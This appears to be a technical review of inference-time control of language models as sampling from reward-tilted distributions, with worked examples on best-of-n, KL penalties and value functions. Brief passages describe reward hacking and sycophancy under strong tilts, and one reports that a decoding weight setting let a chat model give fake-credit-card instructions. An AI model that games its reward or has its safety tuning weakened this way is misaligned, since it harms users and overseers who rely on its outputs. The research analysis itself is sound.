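# Inference-time control of language models as sampling from tilted or bridged target distributions

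## Language models as distributions over whole responses

Inference-time control changes what a language model writes while leaving its weights fixed, whereas the usual approach is to train the model further. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Inference-time methods use a second program to score finished or partial text, and they favour text that scores well. The score might come from unit tests, a grammar, a toxicity classifier, or a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

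Many of these methods fit one description, although their algorithms look quite different. The frozen network, or base model, already assigns a probability to every response it could write. The score reweights those probabilities, and the method is then meant to draw a response from the reweighted distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats all inference-time computation this way, with a verifier (a program or model that judges responses) defining the target and decoding methods serving as samplers or optimisers for it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) identifies the practical benefit of separating errors in the choice of target distribution from errors in sampling from it.

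### The tree of prefixes

Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the base model puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary. The chain rule turns these one-step predictions into a probability for a whole response. Leaving the prompt implicit, a response $w$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ has probability

$$p(w) = p(w_1)\, p(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p(w_T \mid w_1, \dots, w_{T-1}).$$

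The last token is an end-of-sequence marker. Without it, the product would be the probability that a response *begins* with those words, and such probabilities do not add up to one across texts of different lengths. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) therefore count only strings that end in the marker as finished.

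*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) represents the possible responses as a tree. The root is the prompt, and each branch adds one token. Every other node is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the leaves are the finished responses. The probability of a leaf is the product of the next-token probabilities along its path, and the probability that generation passes through a node is the sum of the probabilities of the leaves below it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response, the tree has about $10^{470}$ leaves, which is too many to list.

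Suppose a model's responses are always two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. After A, the second token is x with probability 0.9 or y with probability 0.1; after B, x and y each have probability 0.5. The four possible responses therefore have probabilities 0.72 (Ax), 0.08 (Ay), 0.10 (Bx) and 0.10 (By). If only Ay and Bx are correct answers to the prompt, the most likely response, Ax, is wrong, and the model answers correctly only 18% of the time.

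### Potentials, tilted distributions and distances

A potential $\Phi(w)$ is a non-negative weight on a finished response. Multiplying the base distribution by a potential and rescaling the result so that it sums to one gives a tilted distribution, which then serves as the target:

$$\pi^*(w) = \frac{p(w)\,\Phi(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_w p(w)\,\Phi(w).$$

The normalising constant $Z$, also called the partition function, is the average potential of the base model's responses. In the example, correct answers have potential 1 and wrong answers have potential 0.

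| Response | Base probability | Potential | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ay | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.444 |
| Bx | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.556 |
| By | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to $Z = 0.18$. Because the potential is either 0 or 1, this is the base model's probability of a correct answer, and the target is the base model conditioned on being correct. The two correct responses keep their original 4 to 5 ratio. The probability that the first token is A drops from 0.8 to 0.444, because the base model usually answers incorrectly after A.

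Potentials can also take graded values, such as those supplied by a reward model. If wrong answers had weight 0.1 instead of 0, $Z$ would be 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.262, and Ax would have a target probability of 0.072 / 0.262 = 0.275. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant leaves the target distribution unchanged, since $Z$ is multiplied by the same factor.

Real text has too many possible responses to list in a table. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the normalizing constant $Z$ is intractable because it sums over all possible responses, and that each prompt has its own $Z$. A program can usually compute $p(w)\Phi(w)$ for a given response. The ratio of these values for two responses is how many times likelier the target makes one than the other, but computing either response's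 probability also requires $Z$.

Two measures of distance recur in this literature. The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ is the average log-ratio of the two, with the average taken under $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

In the example, the target gives each of the two surviving responses 1 / 0.18 times its base-model probability, so the divergence of the target from the base model is ln 5.56 = 1.715. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the base model gives probability 0.72 to a response that has probability 0 under the target. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event "the answer is correct", which has probability 1 under the target and 0.18 under the base model, so the distance is 0.82.

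### Drawing whole responses and discarding the bad ones

Rejection sampling draws from the target exactly. It samples complete responses from the base model, checks whether each is correct, and returns the first one that passes. A single draw produces Ay and passes with probability 0.08, and it produces Bx and passes with probability 0.10. Ay therefore makes up 0.08 / 0.18 of the draws that pass, as the target requires. The procedure does not require knowing $Z$.

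$Z$ determines how many draws are needed on average. Each draw passes with probability 0.18, so the average is 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6. The count varies a lot, and about one run in seven still has no accepted response after ten draws. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), which applies rejection to single tokens, notes that the number of trials is an unbiased estimate of $1/Z$, but its reciprocal is a biased estimate of $Z$. In the example, the reciprocal averages 0.376, about twice the true value.

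When the potential is graded, the sampler instead accepts a response $w$ with probability $\Phi(w)/\Phi_{\max}$, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the largest potential any response can have, and it needs $\Phi_{\max}/Z$ draws on average. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, warn that this is feasible only if one can derive a reasonable upper bound on the potential. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* interprets any tilted distribution as the base model conditioned on a hypothetical acceptance, which doesn't require knowing the bound because $\Phi_{\max}$ cancels out of the result.

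At a success rate of 18%, rejection sampling works well, and there is little reason to use a more complex method. It becomes inefficient when acceptable responses are rare. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for seven behaviours, such as profanity or a stray Chinese character. Their benchmark tasks have success probabilities from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-5}$, rejection sampling needs 100,000 draws on average for each accepted response, and these responses were short, at most 50 tokens. None of the less compute-intensive methods they tested was both efficient and faithful to the target.

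Much of this computation is avoidable in principle. Dai and Du attribute the waste to responses that go wrong early but are still generated to the end. In the example, 0.72 of the 0.82 that rejection discards is Ax, so almost nine in ten failures began with A, after which success was already unlikely. Length makes this worse. The computation that whole-response rejection needs scales with what Rohatgi and colleagues call sequence-level coverage, the largest ratio of target to base probability over all responses. Even if the target at most doubles the probability of each step, coverage can reach $2^H$ over $H$ steps, which is about a million at $H = 20$. Rohatgi and colleagues also state that the largest single-step ratio never exceeds the whole-response one, but the two-token example is a counterexample. After A, the target always produces y, which the base model produces one time in ten,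 so the single-step ratio is 10, while the largest whole-response ratio is 5.56.

These are reasons to steer during generation, so that computation goes to promising prefixes. Doing so is difficult because the potential applies to finished text, and the sampler has to choose the first token before any finished text exists.

### How the idea developed

Researchers defined targets of this form before they could sample from them well. An energy-based model specifies a distribution through unnormalised scores, and Parshakova and colleagues built one by multiplying an ordinary next-token model by a potential over features of the complete sequence. They trained a second network to imitate the product, and tested it on binary strings of length 30 that had to contain a fixed motif. With 500 training strings, the second network produced the motif about 280 times as often as the original model, averaged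 over their experiments. With 20,000, the original model had learned the motif on its own and the second network no longer had an advantage.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, turned this into a method of control. They let the user fix averages, for instance that all outputs concern sports and half of them mention a female character, and took as the target whichever distribution meets the conditions with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. When every condition is a hard rule on individual responses, the answer is the zero-one tilt of the table above. Their argument rests on an identity that the example can check. For any distribution $c$ confined to correct answers,

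$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, \pi^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, p).$$

A system that always answers Bx is at a distance of ln(1 / 0.10) = 2.303 = 0.588 + 1.715 from the base model. Every departure from the target adds to this distance. Khalifa and colleagues state that having the formula does not give you samples, and they too trained a new network to produce them.

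A parallel line of work kept the generator frozen and used a separate classifier to guide it. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a 345-million-parameter model that could write in a desired style or its opposite. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's two predictions gives, for each candidate next token, a probability that the text has the desired style. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the generator's hidden states by gradient steps. GeDi also raised the style probability to a power above one and filtered out low-scoring tokens. Krause and colleagues presented both steps as heuristics that worked and did not claim that the output follows a particular distribution over whole responses.

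*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) came closer to the target. Its classifier reads a prefix and predicts the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, which is the quantity exact sampling requires. In a test on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the system was given the first line and had to write a second that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT2-Medium alone never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. GPT2-Medium's failure also suggests why Yang and Klein describe rejection sampling as possible in principle but likely to be very inefficient. FUDGE offers no guarantees, because its classifier is approximate and it considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

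Between 2022 and 2024 several groups recast all this as probabilistic inference, with the base model as the prior and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argued that the common recipe for training on human feedback already approximates such a posterior, and that filtering a model's outputs also approximates one. Lew and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and copies or drops them by weight. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trained models to sample from posteriors for infilling and chains of reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues expressed red-teaming, infilling and verified reasoning with the single formula $p\,\Phi/Z$. The formula is now standard background, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) starts from it to control the risk of bad answers.

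### Sampling is not search

Much practical work requires only one good answer. Best-of-N, for example, searches for one by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Search differs from sampling even in the two-token example, where a search for the most probable correct answer always returns Bx, while a sampler returns Ay in 44% of runs. Both methods are always correct, so they have the same accuracy, but the total variation distance between their output distributions is 0.444.

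Searching for the most probable response can fail badly on longer text. Lew and colleagues optimised hard for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" under a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and got the single word "no". Its probability was only about one in 125,000 (a log probability of −11.74), but every long continuation was even less probable, because the probability of long text is spread over an enormous number of variants. Searching for the highest reward has a different defect. Korbak and colleagues show that a model trained purely to maximise reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response or responses, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want.

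Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in tasks such as translation or summarisation, but they argue that a full distribution also conveys the model's uncertainty and that the most likely output is often poor. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which algorithms designed to maximise reward achieve less of it than algorithms designed to sample. Search has done better in practice than this one constructed case suggests. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), which develops samplers, acknowledges that best-of-N remains a strong baseline and that in most tasks the exact form of the target may not matter.

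Whether the 4-to-5 proportion between Ay and Bx matters depends on what the responses are for. A programmer who needs one function that passes its tests loses nothing if every response is Bx. Someone studying a model's rare failures before release wants to know which ones occur and how often, and the proportion is part of that information.

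## Choosing the target distribution

The potential determines which responses the sampler should produce, and in what proportions, whatever algorithm is used. Two potentials that both favour correct answers can lead to quite different outputs. The table applies six potentials to the two-token example, where Ay and Bx are the correct answers. In this example, a verifier scores those two responses 0.9 and the others 0.1, and a second language model gives Ay and Bx probability 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each.

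| Potential | Ax | Ay | Bx | By | Ay or Bx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0 | 1 |
| Verifier's score | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.369 | 0.041 | 0.664 |
| Verifier's score squared | 0.047 | 0.421 | 0.526 | 0.006 | 0.947 |
| exp(reward/β), with reward 1 if correct and β = 0.5 | 0.335 | 0.275 | 0.344 | 0.047 | 0.619 |
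| Second model's probability | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.260 | 0.065 | 0.468 |
| Base model's own probability | 0.952 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.030 |

### Hard constraints and verifier scores

A potential of 1 or 0 suits rules that allow no exceptions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally. Near misses get zero probability, and permitted responses keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model. If the base model's permitted responses are mostly poor, samples from the target will be too. For instance, an empty JSON object passes a test for valid JSON.

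A verifier that outputs probabilities gives a softer target. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, multiply the base probability $p(w)$ by $V(w)^\alpha$, where $V(w)$ is the verifier's estimate of the probability that response $w$ is correct. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the verifier is calibrated, so that $V(w)$ really is this probability. Then $p(w)V(w)$ is the joint probability that the model writes $w$ and that $w$ is correct. Dividing by $Z$, which is now the base model's accuracy, gives

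$$\pi^*(w) = \frac{p(w)\,\Pr(\text{correct} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{correct})} = \Pr(w \mid \text{correct}).$$

A sample from this posterior can still be wrong. Suppose nobody knows which of the four answers are right, and 0.9 and 0.1 are the true probabilities that each is correct. The base model is then right 24% of the time. The tilt puts 0.664 of the probability on Ay and Bx, so a draw is correct with probability 0.664 × 0.9 + 0.336 × 0.1 = 0.63. The highest achievable probability is 0.9, which requires always choosing Ay or Bx.

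A larger $\alpha$ moves the target towards that ceiling. With $\alpha = 2$, accuracy rises to 0.86, but the target is no longer the posterior given correctness. When $\alpha$ is a whole number, the target is the posterior given that $\alpha$ verifiers with the same scores, judging independently, all accepted the response. With a single verifier, setting $\alpha = 20$, the largest value that Fadeeva and colleagues tried, therefore treats one score as twenty independent judgements.

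The exponent $\alpha$ also affects solution length, because $V(w)$ here is a product of scores for individual reasoning steps. If every step scores 0.95, a ten-step solution has 0.77 times the verifier weight of a five-step solution at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.006 times at $\alpha = 20$.

### Other language models, and the base model itself

Another model's probability can also serve as a potential. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies the general form, in which the target is proportional to a product of several models' probabilities, each raised to its own weight. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool. The product can include the exponential of a reward model's reward. Because the factors are multiplied, a response that any positively weighted model gives a near-zero probability stays improbable whatever the other models assign to it. A negative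 weight favours responses to which a model assigns low probability.

Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyse two-answer questions, assuming that each model's log-odds for the right answer are normally distributed across questions. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, their formula gives an accuracy of 69% for a single model that always picks the answer it favours. Four equally weighted models with independent errors reach 84%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach 74%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

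The last row of the table uses the base model's own probability as the potential, so it needs no outside judge, and the target is proportional to $p(w)^2$. More generally, a target proportional to $p(w)^\alpha$ is called the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples approximately from it and reports single-shot reasoning performance on par with, and sometimes better than, a state-of-the-art method that trains the model by reinforcement learning.

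This choice rests on an empirical premise, stated explicitly in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), that among continuations of the same prompt, those with higher probability under the base model tend to be correct more often. The two-token model violates this premise because its most probable response is wrong, and squaring the probabilities cuts its accuracy from 18% to 3%. As $\alpha$ grows, the target approaches the single most probable response, which for open-ended text can be as useless as the one-word continuation "no" that Lew and colleagues found. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that lowering the sampling temperature is a different operation because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately.

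Wang and colleagues also combine the power with a reward by making the target proportional to $p(w)^\alpha$ times an exponential of the reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the base model's influence, so the target depends only on the reward.

### Reward tilts and the KL penalty

Reward models output scores that can be negative and have no natural scale, so the scores need converting into weights. The standard conversion is $\Phi(w) = \exp(r(w)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta > 0$. A smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger tilt.

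The exponential has a specific justification. Training from human feedback usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a distribution $q$ over responses, the objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r(w)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The target is $\pi^*(w) = p(w)\exp(r(w)/\beta)/Z$, which rearranges to $r(w) = \beta \log\big(Z\pi^*(w)/p(w)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the base model:

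$$J(q) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{Z\,\pi^*(w)}{p(w)} - \log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $q = \pi^*$. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximiser, with score $\beta \log Z$, and any other distribution scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and concludes that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the same identity with $\beta$ defined inversely, as a multiplier on the reward. Wang and colleagues use that convention too, so a large $\beta$ in their work corresponds to a small $\beta$ here.

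In the example, suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. Correct answers get weight $e^2 = 7.389$ and wrong answers weight 1, so $Z = 0.82 + 0.18 \times 7.389 = 2.150$. The resulting target is correct 62% of the time and scores $0.5 \ln 2.150 = 0.383$ on the objective, compared with 0.18 for the base model. The distribution that is always correct, with Ay and Bx in their original proportions, scores $1 - 0.5 \times 1.715 = 0.143$. This is lower than the base model's score because, at this $\beta$, the penalty for leaving the base model outweighs the gain from perfect accuracy. A system that always answers Bx scores even lower, at −0.151.

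Korbak and colleagues (2022) gave this result its Bayesian reading, but the formula is older. Wang and colleagues trace it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can shift the rewards until none is above zero. We can then treat $\exp(r(w)/\beta)$, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that $w$ passes an acceptability test. The base model is the prior, and conditioning on passing the test gives the posterior, which is the tilted distribution. In the example, a correct answer always passes and a wrong one passes with probability $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Rejection sampling with this test takes 3.4 draws on average to accept an answer, compared with 5.6 for the hard constraint.

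This posterior is only as meaningful as the test it conditions on. For a calibrated verifier, the evidence is correctness, and taking $r = \log V$ gives $\exp(r/\beta) = V^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 1/\alpha$. A preference model's reward need not be the logarithm of any event's probability, and when it is not, the acceptability test is only a formal device.

With a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution approaches the hard-constrained one as $\beta$ shrinks. In the example, accuracy rises from 62% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 92% at 0.25 and 99.98% at 0.1. Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution converges to the base model conditioned on success, both in total variation distance and in KL divergence with the expectation taken under the conditioned model. If the expectation is taken under the tilted distribution instead, the KL divergence is infinite for every positive $\beta$, as it is for the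 base model.

That asymmetry affects how the objective ranks imperfect samplers. Suppose one system always answers Bx, while another is right 95% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions within both the correct and the wrong answers. The second is far closer to the hard-constraint target, with a total variation distance of 0.05 compared with 0.444, but at $\beta = 0.05$ the first scores higher on the objective, 0.885 to 0.878. Dymetman argues that this effect contributes to a known problem in reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, where models get more accurate on a single attempt but produce a narrower range of solutions. A trained network usually cannot represent the target exactly, and a small $\beta$ then rewards it for concentrating on a few safe answers.

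The shortfall depends only on accuracy when the sampler keeps the base model's proportions within each class. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive this for an idealised training path. The shortfall is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the current accuracy and one with the target accuracy. For the base model in the example, this gives 0.203, the difference between 0.383 and 0.18.

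### Best-of-n as an implicit target

People who use best-of-n rarely write down a target, but the method has a definite output distribution. Let $F$ be the probability that a base-model response has a reward no higher than some level, and $F^-$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The winner of $n$ draws sits at that level if all the draws are at or below it and at least one reaches it, which has probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. If ties are broken at random, responses with equal rewards keep their base-model proportions. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of every response at the level by

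$$\frac{F^n - (F^-)^n}{F - F^-}.$$

With a pass/fail reward there are only two such factors, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Some value of $\beta$ always reproduces their ratio, so best-of-n is exactly an exponential tilt. In the example, two draws include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.82² = 0.328. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.22, and $\exp(1/\beta) = 2.22$ gives $\beta \approx 1.25$. Five draws correspond to $\beta \approx 0.49$, close to the tilt worked out above. The matching $\beta$ depends on the prompt. If the base model were right half the time, two draws would correspond to $\beta \approx 0.91$.

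With a third reward level, best-of-2 is generally no longer equivalent to an exponential tilt. Suppose wrong answers have reward 0, Ay has 0.5 and Bx has 1. Best-of-2 multiplies their probabilities by 0.82, 1.72 and 1.90 respectively. An exponential tilt would need $\beta$ = 0.67 to match the ratio of Ay's multiplier to that of the wrong answers, but $\beta$ = 1.19 to match the ratio for Bx. Raising Ay's reward from 0.5 to 0.99 would change any exponential tilt but not best-of-2, because the ranking stays the same.

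When ties are negligible, the factor simplifies to $nF^{n-1}$, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives. Its logarithm is $\log n + (n-1)\log F$, so *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-n as an exponential tilt on the logarithm of the reward's rank. This matches a tilt on the raw reward only if $\log F$ is linear in the reward, which means that responses' shortfall from the best possible reward is exponentially distributed.

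This insensitivity to scale is often useful, because a reward model's ranking of two answers is easier to trust than the size of the gap between their scores, and best-of-n uses only the ranking. But it also means a user cannot specify that a small improvement matters little and a large one matters a lot.

#### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Papers commonly give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The formula follows from the factor $nF^{n-1}$, since the average of $\log F$ over the winners is $-1/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound in general. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit. In the two-token example with a pass/fail reward, the true divergence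 of best-of-2 is 0.063, while the formula gives 0.193. From $n = 15$ onwards, the formula exceeds 1.715, the divergence of a system that is always correct.

The formula can still be accurate for long text. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if every response has a different reward and none has a base probability above $\delta$. A pass/fail verifier gives many responses the same reward regardless of length, so this bound doesn't apply, and the formula can overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the base model on tasks such as coding against unit tests. Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate, the probability that the best-of-n response beats a fresh draw from the base model, is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for four draws.

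Increasing $n$ in best-of-n adds computation but also changes the target, so extra draws do not bring the output closer to a distribution fixed in advance. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approximate best-of-n by an exponential tilt whose $\beta$ depends on $n$. They make what they call strong assumptions, including that rewards follow a mixture of bell curves. For a single bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, their formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.42σ for 100 draws and 0.27σ for 10,000. With a pass/fail reward, $\beta$ shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

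#### Soft best-of-n

A small change to the selection step fixes the target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws $n$ responses as before and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. As $n$ grows, the output converges to the exponential tilt at the chosen $\beta$, and the paper proves the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_n) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Phi)}{n\,Z^2}\right),$$

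where $\pi_n$ is the output distribution and $\mathrm{Var}_p(\Phi)$ is the variance of the potential under the base model. With few draws, the method falls well short of its target. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, the target is correct 62% of the time, but soft best-of-2 manages 29% and soft best-of-10 manages 54%.

Strong tilts can require many more draws, because the best responses must appear in the sample before they can be selected. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's general bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 14 draws at $\beta = 0.5$, but requires about 55,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

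These guarantees are looser than necessary. The paper states that the $1/n$ rate is the best possible in general and gives a formula for the exact divergence when there are two outcomes, but direct calculation contradicts that formula. In the example, the formula gives 0.130 at $n = 10$ and 0.013 at $n = 100$, while the actual divergences are 0.014 and about 0.0001. The errors in the output probabilities shrink like $1/n$, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions depends on the square of such errors, so it shrinks like $1/n^2$.

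Other variants also target the exponential tilt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws. According to Wang and colleagues, it approximates the tilt closely when rewards are uniformly distributed. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, draw candidates from a smaller model and multiply each selection weight by the ratio of the large model's probability to the small one's. The target remains the large model's tilted distribution, but the number of draws needed also depends on how much probability the small model gives to responses the large model is likely to write.

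### How strong should the tilt be?

The purpose sometimes determines the strength of the tilt. For example, a researcher studying a model's rare failures needs a hard constraint or a calibrated classifier with $\alpha = 1$, because any other strength would distort the proportions of different failures.

Otherwise $\beta$ sets how much expected reward must increase to justify one more unit of KL divergence from the base model. It has the same units as the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value that worked with one reward model therefore does not carry over to another. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on setting such parameters.

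For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman proposes choosing the desired success rate $\mu$ instead. If the base model succeeds with probability $s$, the corresponding strength is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The example needs $\beta = 0.27$ for a 90% success rate and $\beta = 0.16$ for 99%. A single $\beta$ affects prompts unevenly. At $\beta = 0.5$, success rises from 18% to 62% in the example, but only to 0.7% on a prompt where the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Getting that prompt to 90% would require $\beta = 0.11$. Fixing $\mu$ instead removes the unevenness, but the user then has to estimate $s$ for every prompt, which is hardest where successes are rare.

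When the reward is learned, $\beta$ is usually chosen by trial and error. If $\beta$ is too large, the base model is left almost unchanged. If it is very small, sampling favours responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, and human-judged quality can fall while the reward keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the best setting before that decline the hacking threshold. A stronger tilt can also make unwanted traits more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that stronger optimisation has this effect when the trait is over-represented among high-reward responses.

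*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) chose the reward strength by trying several values on validation data and keeping the one that performed best before reward hacking set in. The selected values were $1/\beta = 0.5$ for ARGS and 1.5 for CD, two methods that use rewards to steer generation before the response is complete. The paper suggests that ARGS needs the weaker setting because it scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. If so, the selected strength partly compensates for the sampler's errors and does not purely reflect how much the reward matters.

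Such a sweep takes little compute at inference time but a lot if every strength needs its own training run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid the retraining. If a tuned model $\pi_\beta$ matches the optimum at strength $\beta$, then $p^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta^{\lambda}$, after normalisation, is the optimum at $\beta/\lambda$. In the example, applying $\lambda = 2$ to the target at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the target at $\beta = 0.25$ and raises accuracy from 62% to 92%. Liu and colleagues apply the mixture one token at a time, which is an approximation and doubles decoding time and memory. They asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and warned against the idea at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 10$ its text began to lose coherence.

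Wang and colleagues fit the weights instead of sweeping over them. They take a small set of prompts, sample several responses to each, obtain the true reward for every response, and adjust all the weights in the pool by gradient ascent to maximise the average true reward. The fit can give a misleading reward model a negative weight. Concentrating on the single best response sometimes maximises the average, which can push the weights towards infinity, so the method includes an optional penalty on large weights.

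## Turning a score on finished text into next-token probabilities

A sampler that writes one token at a time can draw from the target exactly if it knows one number for each prefix. The value $h(s)$ of a prefix $s$ is the average potential of the responses that the base model would go on to write from it:

$$h(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid s)\,\Phi(w).$$

In the two-token example, where Ay and Bx are correct, the base model finishes correctly 10% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B, so $h(A) = 0.1$ and $h(B) = 0.5$. A finished response has no remaining tokens to average over, so $h(w) = \Phi(w)$.

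### The exact next-token rule

Under the target, the probability of passing through a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of the finished responses below it in the tree. The base probability of each of those responses splits into the probability of reaching $s$ and the probability of continuing from there, which gives

$$\pi^*(s) = \sum_w \frac{p(s)\,p(w \mid s)\,\Phi(w)}{Z} = \frac{p(s)\,h(s)}{Z}.$$

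The target's probability for the next token $x$ is the probability of the longer prefix $sx$ divided by that of $s$. $Z$ cancels, and $p(sx)/p(s)$ is the base model's own next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{h(sx)}{h(s)}.$$

The rule makes a token more likely if choosing it raises the value, and less likely if choosing it lowers the value. In the example, the value at the prompt is 0.18. Choosing A lowers the value to 0.1, so the rule multiplies A's probability by 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.556, which takes it from 0.8 to 0.444. Choosing B raises the value to 0.5, so B's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.556. After A, the rule multiplies the probability of y by 1 / 0.1 and that of x by 0, so y becomes certain.

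These probabilities sum to one because the value before a step is the base-weighted average of the values after it:

$$h(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,h(sx).$$

Here 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. At the prompt, the average covers every response, so the value there is $Z$. Probabilists call this averaging property a martingale condition. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* shows that it holds over any number of steps, so the same rule works for a block of tokens such as a line of code or a reasoning step. The block's target probability is its base probability multiplied by the value after it and divided by the value before it.

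Multiplying the ratios along a response confirms that the response gets the right probability. Every intermediate value appears once on top and once underneath, which leaves

$$\frac{h(s_1)}{h(s_0)} \cdot \frac{h(s_2)}{h(s_1)} \cdots \frac{h(w)}{h(s_{T-1})} = \frac{\Phi(w)}{Z}.$$

The factors are 0.556 and 10 for Ay, and 2.778 and 2 for Bx. Both products equal 5.56, or 1 / 0.18. Given $h$, a sampler can therefore draw exactly from the target in a single pass, without discarding any finished response.

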